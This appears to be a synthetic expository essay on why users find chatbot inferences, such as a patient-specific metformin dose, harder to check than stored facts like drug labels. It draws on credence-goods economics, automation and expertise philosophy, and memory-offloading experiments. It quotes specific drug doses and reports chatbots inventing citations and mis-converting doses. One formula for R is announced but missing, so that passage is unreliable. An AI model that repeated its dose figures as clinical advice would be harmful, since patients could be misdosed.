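# Checking stored facts and checking machine-generated inferences

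## What it means to check a stored fact or an inference

People keep much of what they know outside their heads, in notebooks, files, phone contacts and search engines. Cognitive offloading means using an action or a tool outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. A notebook used in this way is an external store. Each time its owner retrieves something from it, she has to decide whether to accept it. Arango-Muñoz calls this the endorsement problem in *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings*. Research on memory aids has mostly assumed that people can make this decision because they monitor the aid's reliability, estimating how often it is right and updating that estimate with experience.

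A language model asked for advice can derive a conclusion, explanation or recommendation that nobody had recorded before, so the user has no record to check it against. The verification asymmetry is the claim that users find such machine-generated inferences harder to check than stored facts. If the claim is right, the assumption about monitoring may hold for the notebook but not for the chatbot.

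Checking, or verification, means getting evidence about whether an output is right by some means other than trusting its source. Reading an answer and finding it convincing hardly qualifies. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) observes that generation makes scientific texts plausible, so their plausibility is poor evidence that they are reliable.

### A printed dose and a recommended dose

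Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes. A current US label, A-S Medication Solutions' *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE tablets, for oral use* (2026), gives an adult maximum of 2,550 mg a day. That number is a stored fact because someone recorded it before the user asked. Anyone can compare a retrieved copy with the record.

Suppose a patient who already takes metformin has kidney disease, with an estimated filtration rate of 40 (the volume of blood the kidneys filter, in millilitres a minute, scaled to body size). A chatbot advises her to take half the maximum dose (1,275 mg). That figure is not in the label's dosing summary, which rules out the drug below a rate of 30, advises against starting it between 30 and 45, and leaves the prescriber to weigh risk against benefit when a patient already on the drug falls below 45. The chatbot's advice is therefore an inference. A mistake could be serious,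 because metformin can cause a rare and sometimes fatal build-up of lactic acid in the blood, and weak kidneys are a risk factor.

But advice to "take half" can also be a stored fact. The label for famotidine, a drug for stomach ulcers, has a table that halves the dose for some patients with reduced kidney function. In the copy held by the FDA, the US regulator, the dose for an active gastric ulcer is 40 mg once a day with normal kidneys, and at most 20 mg once a day (or 40 mg every other day) when creatinine clearance, another measure of kidney function, is between 30 and 60. A chatbot that recommended half the usual dose to such a patient could be repeating a stored fact, and a reader could confirm the dose on the label in a minute.

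Even for metformin, the answer depends on which records the user can reach. According to the French drug bulletin Prescrire, the European regulator set a daily maximum in 2016 of 2,000 mg for filtration rates of 45 to 59 and 1,000 mg for rates of 30 to 44. A user with that document could look up the limit for a patient at 40 and find that the chatbot's 1,275 mg exceeds it by 275 mg. With only the American summary, she would have nothing to compare the chatbot's figure with.

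A user can check whether a stored fact matches what was stored and whether it is true. A perfect lookup shows only that the copy matches the record. MedWatch's *Summary of Pepcid Labeling Changes* (2001), a notice from the FDA's safety programme about the branded form of famotidine, illustrates the difference. Until that year, the label called for dose adjustments only when creatinine clearance fell below 10. The new label raised the threshold to 50 because patients with moderately weak kidneys had suffered side effects in the central nervous system. (The current label puts it at 60.) A nurse who looked up the dose in 2000 for a patient with a clearance of 30 would have read the record correctly but received advice that the manufacturer soon withdrew.

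Records can also be too cautious. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed metformin because of concerns that the evidence did not justify the label's ban on its use in patients with moderately reduced kidney function. EMA's *Metformin and metformin-containing medicines* (2016) adds that the product information differed between countries and no longer agreed with clinical guidelines. The agency lifted the ban for these patients and recommended reduced doses. A doctor who had checked the advice "take half" against a European label a year earlier could well have rejected it, even though the agency would soon give similar advice.

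Ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of both the user and the aid. The label is ground truth for what the label contains, but it is only evidence for what the patient should take. For difficult patients, ground truth may be no firmer than the considered opinion of specialists. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses in three invented cases of acute kidney injury. Beforehand, the investigators, who were specialists in kidney disease, intensive care, pharmacology and pharmacy, reviewed the literature separately and then agreed on the right doses. They scored the chatbots' answers against these doses and against LexiComp, a reference that hospitals commonly use. The same answers from Claude scored 69.3% for agreement with the specialists' consensus and 27.7% for agreement with LexiComp.

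### Four grades of check

An answer that cites a source invites checks of increasing depth. A user can establish that

- the source exists;
- it contains what the answer attributes to it;
- it supports the conclusion drawn from it;
- the conclusion is sound, all things considered.

A user can confirm that a source exists by searching for it, and can confirm its content by reading a copy. These checks require little beyond access to the record, and together they establish whether a stored fact matches it. Judging whether a source supports a claim takes some skill, because the user must know which differences matter. A study of adults on dialysis may not apply well to a child on dialysis, but a reader who does not know that children clear drugs differently has no reason to object. Judging whether an inference is sound takes the most skill. Munar and Singh (2007), in *Drug Dosing Adjustments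 in Patients with Chronic Kidney Disease*, list lower doses and longer intervals between doses as ways of adjusting for weak kidneys, so a reviewer has to know which suits the drug. The input may also be misleading. EMA's *Guideline on the evaluation of the pharmacokinetics of medicinal products* warns that creatinine clearance may overestimate true filtration, in which case the patient's kidneys are filtering less than the figure on her chart and half the dose may still be too much.

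The chatbots in the antibiotic study passed and failed at different grades. Gemini cited sources in six of its 18 answers. The investigators could trace the sources in only three of those, and in one of the three the sources were invented. ChatGPT cited sources in 14 answers, and all of them were real, but one answer attached a reference to the wrong claim and four used sources that did not fit the patient's age. Perplexity cited sources in 15 answers, and all of them were real and suited to the patient's age and condition, yet its doses scored 69.3% for agreement with the specialists. These percentages are a poor guide to current systems, because each chatbot gave only 18 answers across three cases and the models date from the summer of 2025, but the gap between good sources and right doses does not depend on the exact figures.

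A stored fact needs the skilled checks as much as an inference does if the user wants to know that it is true. For a drug label, however, a manufacturer and a regulator have usually done them already by examining the evidence for the maximum dose. Later readers can rely on that work by confirming that they have the right label. Nobody has examined the advice that this patient take half that dose. *Epistemic Infrastructures* argues that each new reader of a scientific text has to verify it again, and that some checks take only a skim while others require following the internal logic of the argument. When an inference is made for one patient, the first person to check it is likely to be the patient or her doctor, who has no earlier checks to rely on.

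### When a check pays

Two numbers describe how well a check separates correct outputs from wrong ones. The detection rate, h, is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that it flags as wrong. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a paper on verifying the reasoning of language models, uses statistical terms for the same quantities. Its type-I error is the share of wrong answers that the check accepts, or 1 − h, and its type-II error is f. The paper measures both errors against a "strong" verifier, a resource-intensive check that stands in for ground truth.

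Let q be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong output, M the loss from rejecting a right one, and c the cost of the check. A user who accepts everything expects to lose q·L. A user who checks, and rejects whatever the check flags, pays c each time. She still loses L when an error slips through, which happens with probability q·(1 − h), and she loses M when she throws away a good answer, which happens with probability (1 − q)·f. Comparing the two totals, checking pays when

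q·h·L > c + (1 − q)·f·M

The left side is the loss that the check averts. The right side is its price plus the harm done by false alarms.

The inequality leaves out the cost of correcting an error after a check catches it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) includes this cost in a formal model of workers who hand tasks to an AI system. A worker who detects an error redoes the task herself, and the model counts the expected cost of redoing it. The inequality can account for this if L is the loss from a wrong output minus the cost of correcting it. The model also lets the worker choose how much effort to spend on checking, whereas the inequality takes the check as given. The model's cost formula has no term for false alarms, which turn out to matter when reviewers are unskilled.

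To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose q = 0.1, L = 100 and M = 20, so one output in ten is wrong and accepting a wrong output does five times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A lookup uses 1 unit, catches 95% of errors and raises no false alarms. A layperson reviewing a dosing recommendation uses 20 units, catches 30% of errors and wrongly objects to 20% of sound advice. A specialist also uses 20 units, but catches 90% of errors (h = 0.9) and wrongly objects to 5% of sound advice (f = 0.05).

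| | Lookup | Layperson's review | Specialist's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss averted, q·h·L | 9.5 | 3 | 9 |
| Cost of check plus false alarms | 1 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| Does it pay at L = 100? | yes | no | no |
| Loss L above which it pays | about 11 | about 787 | about 232 |
| Chance that an output which passes is wrong | 0.6% | 8.9% | 1.2% |

The last row shows errors that pass the check as a share of everything that passes: q·(1 − h) / [q·(1 − h) + (1 − q)·(1 − f)]. Without a check, this share would be 10%, so the layperson's check lowers it by about one percentage point.

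In a run of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. The lookup misses 5 of them. The layperson misses 70, and each miss is a case of overreliance, which means accepting an aid's output when it is wrong, even though she checked. She raises 210 objections, 180 of them to good advice. Giving her unlimited free time (c = 0) would not help if her skill stayed the same, because her review would avert a loss of 3 but its false alarms would add a loss of 3.6.

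The specialist's review fails the test at L = 100 only because it is expensive. It becomes worthwhile once the loss from a wrong dose, L, exceeds about 232, as it plausibly does when the dose is dangerous. At very high stakes the layperson's review is also worthwhile, since catching three errors in ten is better than catching none. The chance of error remaining after her review is still 8.9%, because it does not depend on L.

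The lookup's excellent numbers hold for retrieval errors, where the copy differs from the record, but they overstate how well it tests whether a fact is true. Suppose a fifth of the errors are in the record itself, as with the famotidine threshold before 2001. The lookup catches none of those, so its overall detection rate drops from 0.95 to 0.76, and the remaining chance of error rises from 0.6% to about 2.6%. That is still far better than the layperson does when checking the inference. An over-cautious record, like the European metformin labels before 2016, would also raise f above zero.

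### Three versions of the claim

Writers who claim there is a verification asymmetry can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

The mildest version is that inferences take more work to check, on average, than stored facts do. In the inequality, this is a claim about c. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), on research carried out largely by AI agents, suggests why. A reviewer of someone else's 200-line script has to reconstruct the author's logic before she can judge it, and the deeper the chain of inference, the more she has to rebuild, since an error at a skipped step can compound. The paper concludes that the researcher ends up doing nearly as much mental work as she would have done without the agent. This compares checking a piece of work with producing it, which is often what "verification asymmetry" means. The claim about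 stored facts follows if we add that looking one up takes far less work than deriving an answer. Because the claim is about averages, it allows exceptions, and Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that some solutions are much easier to verify than to find.

A stronger version is that users cannot detect errors beyond their own competence. This is a claim about the gap between h and f. When the two are equal, a user is as likely to flag a right answer as a wrong one, so checking yields no evidence. In the self-published paper *Limits of Truth*, Pesce (2026) calls the point past which a person can no longer judge an answer her "discernment horizon". The same person can be on either side of it, depending on the subject. Winter, drawing on his own experience in the essay *The Verification Asymmetry*, says that he can audit a model's claims one by one in his own field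 but cannot judge its advice on taxing a trust.

Taken literally, the competence version is too strong, because outsiders can see some errors in expert work. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, gives examples of quick checks that confirm an answer without rebuilding it, such as putting a claimed solution back into the equation or seeing whether a probability lies between 0 and 1. It argues that the tasks for which AI is most useful, such as unfamiliar problems and open-ended modelling, have no such check, so verifying them still requires full competence. One answer in the antibiotic study contained both an error that an outsider could catch and one that an outsider could not. For a two-year-old weighing 10 kg, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day and reported this as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. The correct conversion is 1.3 to 1.7, which anyone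 with a calculator could find. The dose was also well below the 800 to 1,200 mg a day that the specialists' consensus implies for her weight, and no arithmetic on the answer alone would reveal that. A parent who corrected the conversion would still have had an underdose. Hambrick and colleagues conclude that chatbots may appeal most where specialists are scarce, and that such places may be least equipped to notice subtle mistakes.

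The most far-reaching version is that users cannot monitor the reliability of aids that reason, because they cannot tell which inferences are wrong. Monitoring requires a record of the aid's past outputs and knowledge of which were right. Suppose the layperson above keeps a tally of her objections. At q = 0.1 she objects to 21% of outputs. If the aid's error rate doubles to q = 0.2, she objects to 22%. She could use the worse aid for months without noticing, whereas the person doing lookups would see her tally rise from 9.5% to 19% and know that something had changed.

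This does not establish the monitoring version, which also requires that a user can learn how reliable the aid is only through her own checks. She might instead learn this by seeing how things turn out, comparing several aids, or reading a trial run by specialists. But the average reliability found in a trial may not hold for her own case. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 invented patients with chronic kidney disease. They warn that overall accuracy can hide how differently models behave where the guidelines are uncertain. The metformin patient is such a case, because the American label leaves the decision to judgment at that patient's filtration rate.

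## Judging work one could not have done oneself, 1973 to 2001

Long before chatbots, people judged doctors, mechanics and control systems by results, other advisers' opinions and specialists' findings. Economists, psychologists and philosophers had already worked out much of what people can and cannot learn from such evidence.

### Services the buyer cannot judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson classified goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good by inspecting it before they pay, but they have to buy and use an experience good to learn its quality. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter's *The Economics of Credence Goods* gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase.

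Repairs and medical treatment are the standard cases. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* points out that when a mechanic replaces brake shoes too early, the new ones work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. A patient who has lost a healthy appendix likewise gets on as well as one who needed the operation. Bad outcomes can mislead too. A wisdom tooth that was in perfect condition at the last check-up may start to hurt, so the pain does not prove that the dentist neglected it.

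Schwarz's lecture slides *Credence Goods* (2020) give two definitions of a credence good. It is either a good for which an expert knows better than the consumer what quality she needs, or one whose quality she cannot observe even after consuming it. Both fit the metformin patient from the previous section, whom a chatbot advised to take half the maximum dose. She does not know what dose her kidneys can handle, and she can learn almost nothing about that from feeling well afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that lactic acid builds up dangerously in 1 patient in 10,000 a year on a suitable dose and in 10 in 10,000 on an excessive one. If she initially thinks her dose is equally likely to be suitable or excessive, a year without harm should lower her estimate that it is excessive from 50% to 49.98%. An agency that followed 100,000 patients on each dose for a year would expect about 10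 cases on the suitable dose and 100 on the excessive one, and could hardly miss the difference.

Nelson's classes do not correspond exactly to stored facts and inferences. A retrieved maximum dose resembles a search good, because the user can compare it with the label before acting on it. A chatbot's inference about why a printer has jammed is more like an experience good, because the user can try the remedy and see whether the printer works. Advice about a dose is a credence good, because the person who takes the dose can tell little from the results about whether the advice was right.

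Economists began studying credence goods mainly because of fraud. An expert who both diagnoses a problem and sells the cure can sell too much of it, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, note that customers still worry about this after paying. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, modelled a competitive market whose customers cannot assess the service they need either before or after buying it, and found no equilibrium without fraud. A chatbot may have no motive to cheat, but customers who cannot detect a fraudulent diagnosis cannot detect an honest mistake either, so competition for their custom is a weak safeguard against bad advice.

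### Supervising a machine that does the job better

The buyer of a credence good never had the expert's skill, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how people who do have a skill can lose it. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need to take unusual actions and need more skill than in normal running, yet they have had little practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later generations of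 operators would not have those skills.

An operator who only watches a process, without taking over, still has to know what correct behaviour looks like, which is hard when the right temperature or pressure changes throughout the process. She also has to stay attentive. Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happened. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

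Bainbridge's most serious objection was that even an attentive operator faced "an impossible task". A computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person can, and can take more factors into account, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it.

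The inequality in the previous section treated the detection rate h and the error rate q as independent. Bainbridge's argument suggests that h falls when the supervisor stops practising, and perhaps also when errors become rare. If h does fall as errors become rare, supervisors of a more reliable aid would catch a smaller share of its errors. The evidence on attention applies only loosely to chatbots, because a user reads an answer she asked for rather than watching a dial for hours. The argument about skill applies better, at least to a doctor who lets a machine work out doses she used to work out herself.

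Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If they must monitor the computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer should use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient, so that they can trace a decision back to the point where they disagree. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

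### Believing an expert whose reasons one cannot assess

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) asked whether a layperson can rationally believe something when she cannot assess the evidence for it. She may not have carried out the necessary inquiry, may lack the competence to do so, and may be unable to judge an expert's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig argued that her belief can still be rational if she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, he argued, a very large share of beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational.

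Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, for which about 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting data. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

Hardwig concluded that a rational layperson should usually defer to experts. She can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can judge whether it is good, and she may have to accept that it is not even if it still seems good to her. She might expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but to confirm a suspicion that her doctor is incompetent, she would generally have to know what doctors know. She can ask other doctors, but then she depends on them as well. As an important exception, Hardwig allowed that she can reasonably refuse to defer if she has grounds to think that the expert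 is biased, lying or protecting colleagues.

Philosophers disagree about whether such indirect reasons are evidence. Hardwig held that they bear on whether the expert knows what he is talking about but are not evidence that what he says is true. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis". The dispute matters because checking, as defined in the previous section, has to yield evidence on whether an output is right. For someone deciding what dose to take, Almassi has the better position. Suppose one adviser's doses are right 95% of the time and another's 60%. Learning which adviser recommended the dose should change the patient's estimate of how likely it is to be right, even though it adds nothing to the pharmacological case. Hardwig thought most of his argument would still hold despite this objection, so long as the layperson's reasons depend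 on the expert's.

In Hardwig's account, a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. For a printed maximum dose, the chain ends with the manufacturer and the regulator. But when a chatbot derives a dose for one patient, there may be nobody at the end of the chain who has carried out the inquiry. The patient could still have good reason to trust the dose if she knew that the chatbot's recommendations in cases like hers had usually proved right.

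### When a right answer can be demonstrated

The psychologists Laughlin and Ellis (1986) studied when a group solving a mathematical problem will adopt a correct answer that one member proposes. They set out four conditions for an answer to be demonstrable, meaning that its proponent can show the others that it is correct. The table applies these conditions to the two pieces of information about metformin.

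| Condition | Retrieved maximum dose | Advice to take half of it |
|---|---|---|
| The group agrees on a system for settling the question | Met: the label settles what the label allows | Partly met: American and European rules differ |
| There is enough information to reach the answer | Met: the label gives the figure | Not met by the American dosing summary, which leaves the decision to the prescriber |
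| Members who could not solve the problem can recognise a right answer | Met: the patient can compare two numbers | Not met for most patients, though a specialist may manage |
| The member with the right answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it | Met: the chatbot can point to the label | Unclear: the chatbot can argue at length whether or not the dose is right |

The ability to recognise a right answer matters most here. Giving a knowledgeable member time to explain helps the group only if the others can tell a good explanation from a bad one. A patient can ask a chatbot to explain its advice as often as she likes, but the explanations do not give her the knowledge to spot a plausible mistake.

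Whether an answer is demonstrable depends partly on who is judging it and what they can look up, since access to another record, such as the European limits, can change the result. *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams* similarly argues that the original concept is not well suited to teams whose members differ in expertise, and revises each of the conditions. Researchers have since also applied demonstrability to AI explanations.

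### Aids that know more than their users

Arnold and Sutton (1998) included the user's expertise in their theory of technology dominance, which concerns cases where a computerised decision aid, rather than its user, effectively controls the decision. They worked in accounting, where firms were giving auditors software that embodied specialists' judgement. They predicted that novices would rely on an aid less as they gained experience of the task, and that more experienced people would rely on it more when the task was complex. When the aid embodies more expertise than the user has, the risk of a poor decision grows as the user's expertise falls. When the two are well matched, relying on the aid should improve decisions, because the user can treat it as a second opinion. Like Bainbridge, they expected long use to erode users' skill.

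Even if the prediction about risk is correct, a novice may still do better with the aid than without it. Suppose a junior auditor is right 60% of the time alone and the aid is right 90% of the time. If she accepts everything, her accuracy rises to 90%, but she acts on all the aid's errors. A senior auditor who catches and corrects half of those errors, without overruling any sound advice, is right 95% of the time. So the novice gains more from the aid but catches none of its mistakes, and if an update made the aid much worse, her decisions would worsen with it.

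The theory consists of predictions, so it cannot establish how often users are dominated in practice. It also includes little about how a novice could protect herself, other than by becoming more expert.

### Five kinds of evidence for a novice

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that Hardwig had given too little attention to a novice's options. Someone who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than another's. Goldman considered a novice who hears two experts disagree and has no opinion of her own that she can use to decide between them. She might draw on

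- the arguments that each expert presents;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases;
- the experts' track records.

Goldman was writing about people. To test his list on machines, suppose one chatbot gives 1,275 mg as the highest safe dose for the metformin patient and another gives 1,000 mg.

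The patient could start by comparing their arguments. Goldman distinguished esoteric statements, whose truth only experts can judge, from exoteric ones, which a novice can check. The patient can find faults in the exoteric parts of a chatbot's argument, as she could in a doctor's. The wrong unit conversion in the meropenem advice, described in the previous section, was one such fault, but most of what determines the dose is esoteric.

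Goldman thought that a novice could also learn something from how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point her opponent makes and the opponent rebuts none of hers, the novice may reasonably infer that she knows more. He considered quick and smooth replies a much weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without superior knowledge. Neither sign helps much with chatbots. Judging by who wins the debate assumes that someone who knows less will run out of replies, but a language model can usually produce a fluent case for either dose on request. A debate between the two chatbots could still help by bringing up something the patient can check. If one of them objected that the European regulator caps the dose at 1,000 mg, the patient could look up the cap without having to judge who had argued better.

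Agreement from further advisers is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman gave the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no support to his opinion, even if they are all as reliable as he is. A second adviser's agreement adds support only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. An adviser can meet this condition by reaching the conclusion from separate evidence, or by examining the first adviser's reasons critically enough to reject a bad one. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, disputes Goldman's principle that opinions without this independence add nothing, though he accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea.

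Chatbots may not be even partly independent, because developers train them on overlapping texts with similar methods. Five of them could recommend 1,275 mg because they had all learned the same mistaken rule of thumb. Later researchers have worked out mathematically how much weight agreement deserves when advisers share errors. Disagreement is easier for a novice to use. If two chatbots give different figures for the highest safe dose, a patient with no medical skill can tell that at least one is wrong.

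Goldman treated a degree or licence as a sign that established experts were satisfied with the holder's methods and knowledge. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a trial run by specialists, such as the test of antibiotic doses by Hambrick and colleagues. A patient can learn far more from such a trial than from questioning the chatbot herself, but the results apply only to the version the specialists tested and to cases like those they set. Medical licensing also rests on the assumption that a person who can answer the examiners' questions can handle other cases, which may not hold for a machine.

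Evidence about interests is often the easiest for a novice to obtain. Goldman cited a study of published reports on new cancer drugs (Friedberg et al., 1999), which found that 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A chatbot has no fee or reputation to protect, so the patient has less reason to suspect it of covering for its peers, which was one of Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer. The company that runs it does have interests, and she can find out some of them, but it is harder to find out whether they have affected a particular answer. A model trained on the reports in that study could also reproduce their bias even if its developer had no stake in the drugs. Goldman had warned that novices struggle to detect a bias shared by a whole field. Checking for conflicts of interest would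 also not detect an honest mistake.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence. A novice can use them even though she cannot judge the expert's answers when they are given, because anyone can later check some statements that only experts could judge at first. In 2000, an ordinary person could not judge a prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day could see whether it was right. Similarly, a car owner can see that a mechanic's repair worked without knowing why. An expert who is repeatedly right on questions with many possible answers is unlikely to be guessing.

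This also works for machines, as long as the answers become apparent. Credence goods are harder to judge because their quality may never become apparent to the person who uses them. Goldman included medical treatment among his examples and said that novices could see a malfunctioning system recover "faster than untreated systems do". But a patient watching her own recovery has no untreated patients to compare herself with. Someone else has to make the comparison or score the advice against doses that specialists have agreed on. The agency following 100,000 patients on each dose could make the comparison. If the advice is scored instead, and the chatbot has learned published answers to the test questions, a good score may show that it can retrieve stored facts but reveal little about its inferences.

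Most of the other indirect evidence depends on track records too. A specialist's approval of a chatbot is weak evidence unless the specialist has a record of judging well, and agreement among advisers adds support only if the novice has some reason to think them reliable. Goldman believed that trust could spread from a few experts whose records novices had verified, first to the people they trained and then to others they vouched for. That argument is weaker for a new version of a chatbot, because an update can change its behaviour in ways nobody has tested. The patient can catch an arithmetic slip, a contradiction between two chatbots or an obvious commercial interest on her own, but to learn how often the advice is right, she generally needs a record that someone better placed to judge has checked.

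## How people monitor external memory, 1985 to 2026

Someone who looks up a phone number in her own notebook is better placed to notice an error than the metformin patient. She wrote the number down herself and may half remember it, and if it is wrong, she will find out when she calls. Psychologists and philosophers developed their ideas about monitoring memory aids largely from cases like hers.

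### Remembering who or what remembers

In 1985 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and two colleagues described how couples divide the work of remembering, an arrangement they called transactive memory. One partner may keep track of birthdays and the other of insurance, so each needs to remember only who knows what. People treat tools similarly. Dupre and Ball (2026), in *Let it go*, cite a study by Sparrow and colleagues in which people who expected to find information online remembered less of it but more about where to find it.

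The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a record can become part of its owner's mind. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. One condition for the notebook to count as part of his mind was that he automatically endorses whatever he finds there, much as other people trust their memories without questioning them. This works well as long as nobody else writes in the notebook. If someone changed an address, Otto would go to the wrong street, because he would have no memory of the right one to check it against.

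### Choosing an aid and accepting its answer

Most people depend less on a single record than Otto does, so they have choices to make. In *Scaffolded Memory and Metacognitive Feelings*, Arango-Muñoz (2013) distinguishes two problems. The selection problem is whether to solve a task in one's head or with an aid. The endorsement problem is whether to accept the resulting answer, whether it came from memory or from an aid. Arango-Muñoz thinks that Otto does not face these problems when he uses his notebook, but would if he turned to a phone he seldom used.

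In this account, feelings guide both decisions. When someone faces a question, her mind evaluates its own memory and produces a positive or negative feeling, often before the answer arrives. Asked for the capital of Spain, she may feel that she knows it before she thinks of "Madrid", which encourages her to search her memory instead of reaching for her phone. Feelings also help her judge the result. If "Sydney" comes to mind as the capital of Australia but she does not feel confident, she can decline to accept it. An entry in a file can also seem familiar or strange. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, suggest that people combine this feeling with their past experience of the file when deciding whether they put an entry there.

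Such feelings are imperfect guides even to one's own memory. Arango-Muñoz notes that the usual link between confidence and accuracy seems not to hold in eyewitness reports. Inferences pose a further difficulty because familiarity depends on having met the answer before. The metformin patient has never seen the right dose for her kidneys, so a wrong dose may feel no stranger to her than the right one.

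*A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019) tested how people solve the selection problem. In the first experiment, participants studied 40 word pairs at a time and could save up to half of them on the computer. In the test that followed, they gained 20 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. On some trials they could give up 3 points for help, which showed them the first two letters of the missing word if they had saved the pair. Because a right answer left them 40 points better off than a wrong one, help was worth taking if it raised their chance of being right by more than 3/40, or 7.5 percentage points. Across four experiments, participants tended to save the hardest pairs, and their confidence in their own memory predicted whether they used what they had saved. But the saved letters were never wrong, so participants had to judge only their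 own memory and how much the letters would help.

Michaelian, in *Metacognition and Endorsement* (2012), asks how people can form justified beliefs from sources that are sometimes wrong. He divides belief formation into a process that produces information and a process that decides whether to accept it. Only accepted information becomes a belief, so what matters is R, the share of accepted items that are right. In the notation used earlier for checks, where q is the source's error rate, h the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate,

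Michaelian adapted his formula for R from research on lie detection, because a retrieved memory is somewhat like testimony from one's past self. The formula applies equally well to notebooks. If a file has one wrong entry in a thousand, R is 99.9% even when its owner accepts everything, so automatic endorsement is good enough. If a source is wrong 40% of the time, accepting everything gives an R of only 60%. A good check, with a detection rate h of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.1, would raise R to 93%, while the layperson's check in the dosing example would raise it to only 63%. Someone who cannot check well therefore depends almost entirely on the source's reliability, and needs some way to find out how reliable it is.

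### What happens when an aid becomes unreliable

If people monitor their aids, they should rely less on one that starts to fail. Pereira and colleagues summarise two sets of experiments that support this. In one, Storm and Stone (2015) gave people a list of words in a file and then a second list to learn. Participants remembered the second list better when they believed they had saved the file and could return to it, presumably because they could stop holding the first list in mind. The benefit disappeared when participants had found saving unreliable. Storm and Stone suggested that people had stopped trusting the file and gone back to memorising its contents. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the benefit they measured was in memory for the second list.

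Weis and Wiese (2019) measured reliance more directly. Their participants had to rotate figures, either in their heads or on the screen by turning a knob. They used the knob less when it became less reliable, and also when the researchers led them to believe it was less reliable than it was, so what people hear about an aid can change their behaviour as much as what they see it do.

The knob is an important case because it stores nothing. It rotates a figure at the user's request, much as a chatbot calculates a dose, so people can evidently monitor some aids that process information as well as aids that store it. But the user watches the figure turn, and can presumably see when it does not turn as she intended. A wrong number on a calculator's display is harder to spot, and experimenters later rigged calculators to test whether people would notice.

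Monitoring through experience seems to depend on four assumptions. None of these researchers sets them out as a list, so they are a reconstruction of what must hold if experience is to keep a user's trust at the right level:

- failures show when they happen;
- the user has an independent trace, such as her own memory, to compare with what the aid returns;
- the aid's past reliability predicts its future reliability;
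- the user's trust changes with her experience of the aid.

A dead phone battery fits the list well. The owner sees the failure at once, expects an old battery to fail again, and starts carrying a charger. A chatbot's advice about a dose may not fit it at all. A wrong dose looks like a right one, the patient has no remembered dose to compare it with, an update can change how the chatbot answers, and she may never learn whether she should have trusted the advice. But stored records can also fail unnoticed, which makes the contrast with inferences less sharp.

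### A word slipped into a list

Risko, Kelly and colleagues, in *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation* (2019), secretly altered people's files. In their first experiment, 72 students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed each word into a text file. The researcher then switched off the screen while the student counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file reappeared, students wrote down the words they had heard, consulting the file if they wished, and rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that they had heard each one. The first three lists went normally, but on the fourth the researcher added a word to the file during the counting, at the top of the list for half the students and in the middle for the others.

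All 72 students wrote down the added word. When it was in the middle, their mean confidence that they had heard it was 79%, nearly the same as the 81% for genuine words in that position. When it was at the top, their mean confidence was 46%, compared with 70% for genuine words there. The 70% suggests that students doubted the added word at the top partly because they were less sure of any first word. When the researchers said that they might have added a word and asked which one it was, 53% of students identified it if it was at the top and 28% if it was in the middle, compared with about 5% expected from guessing.

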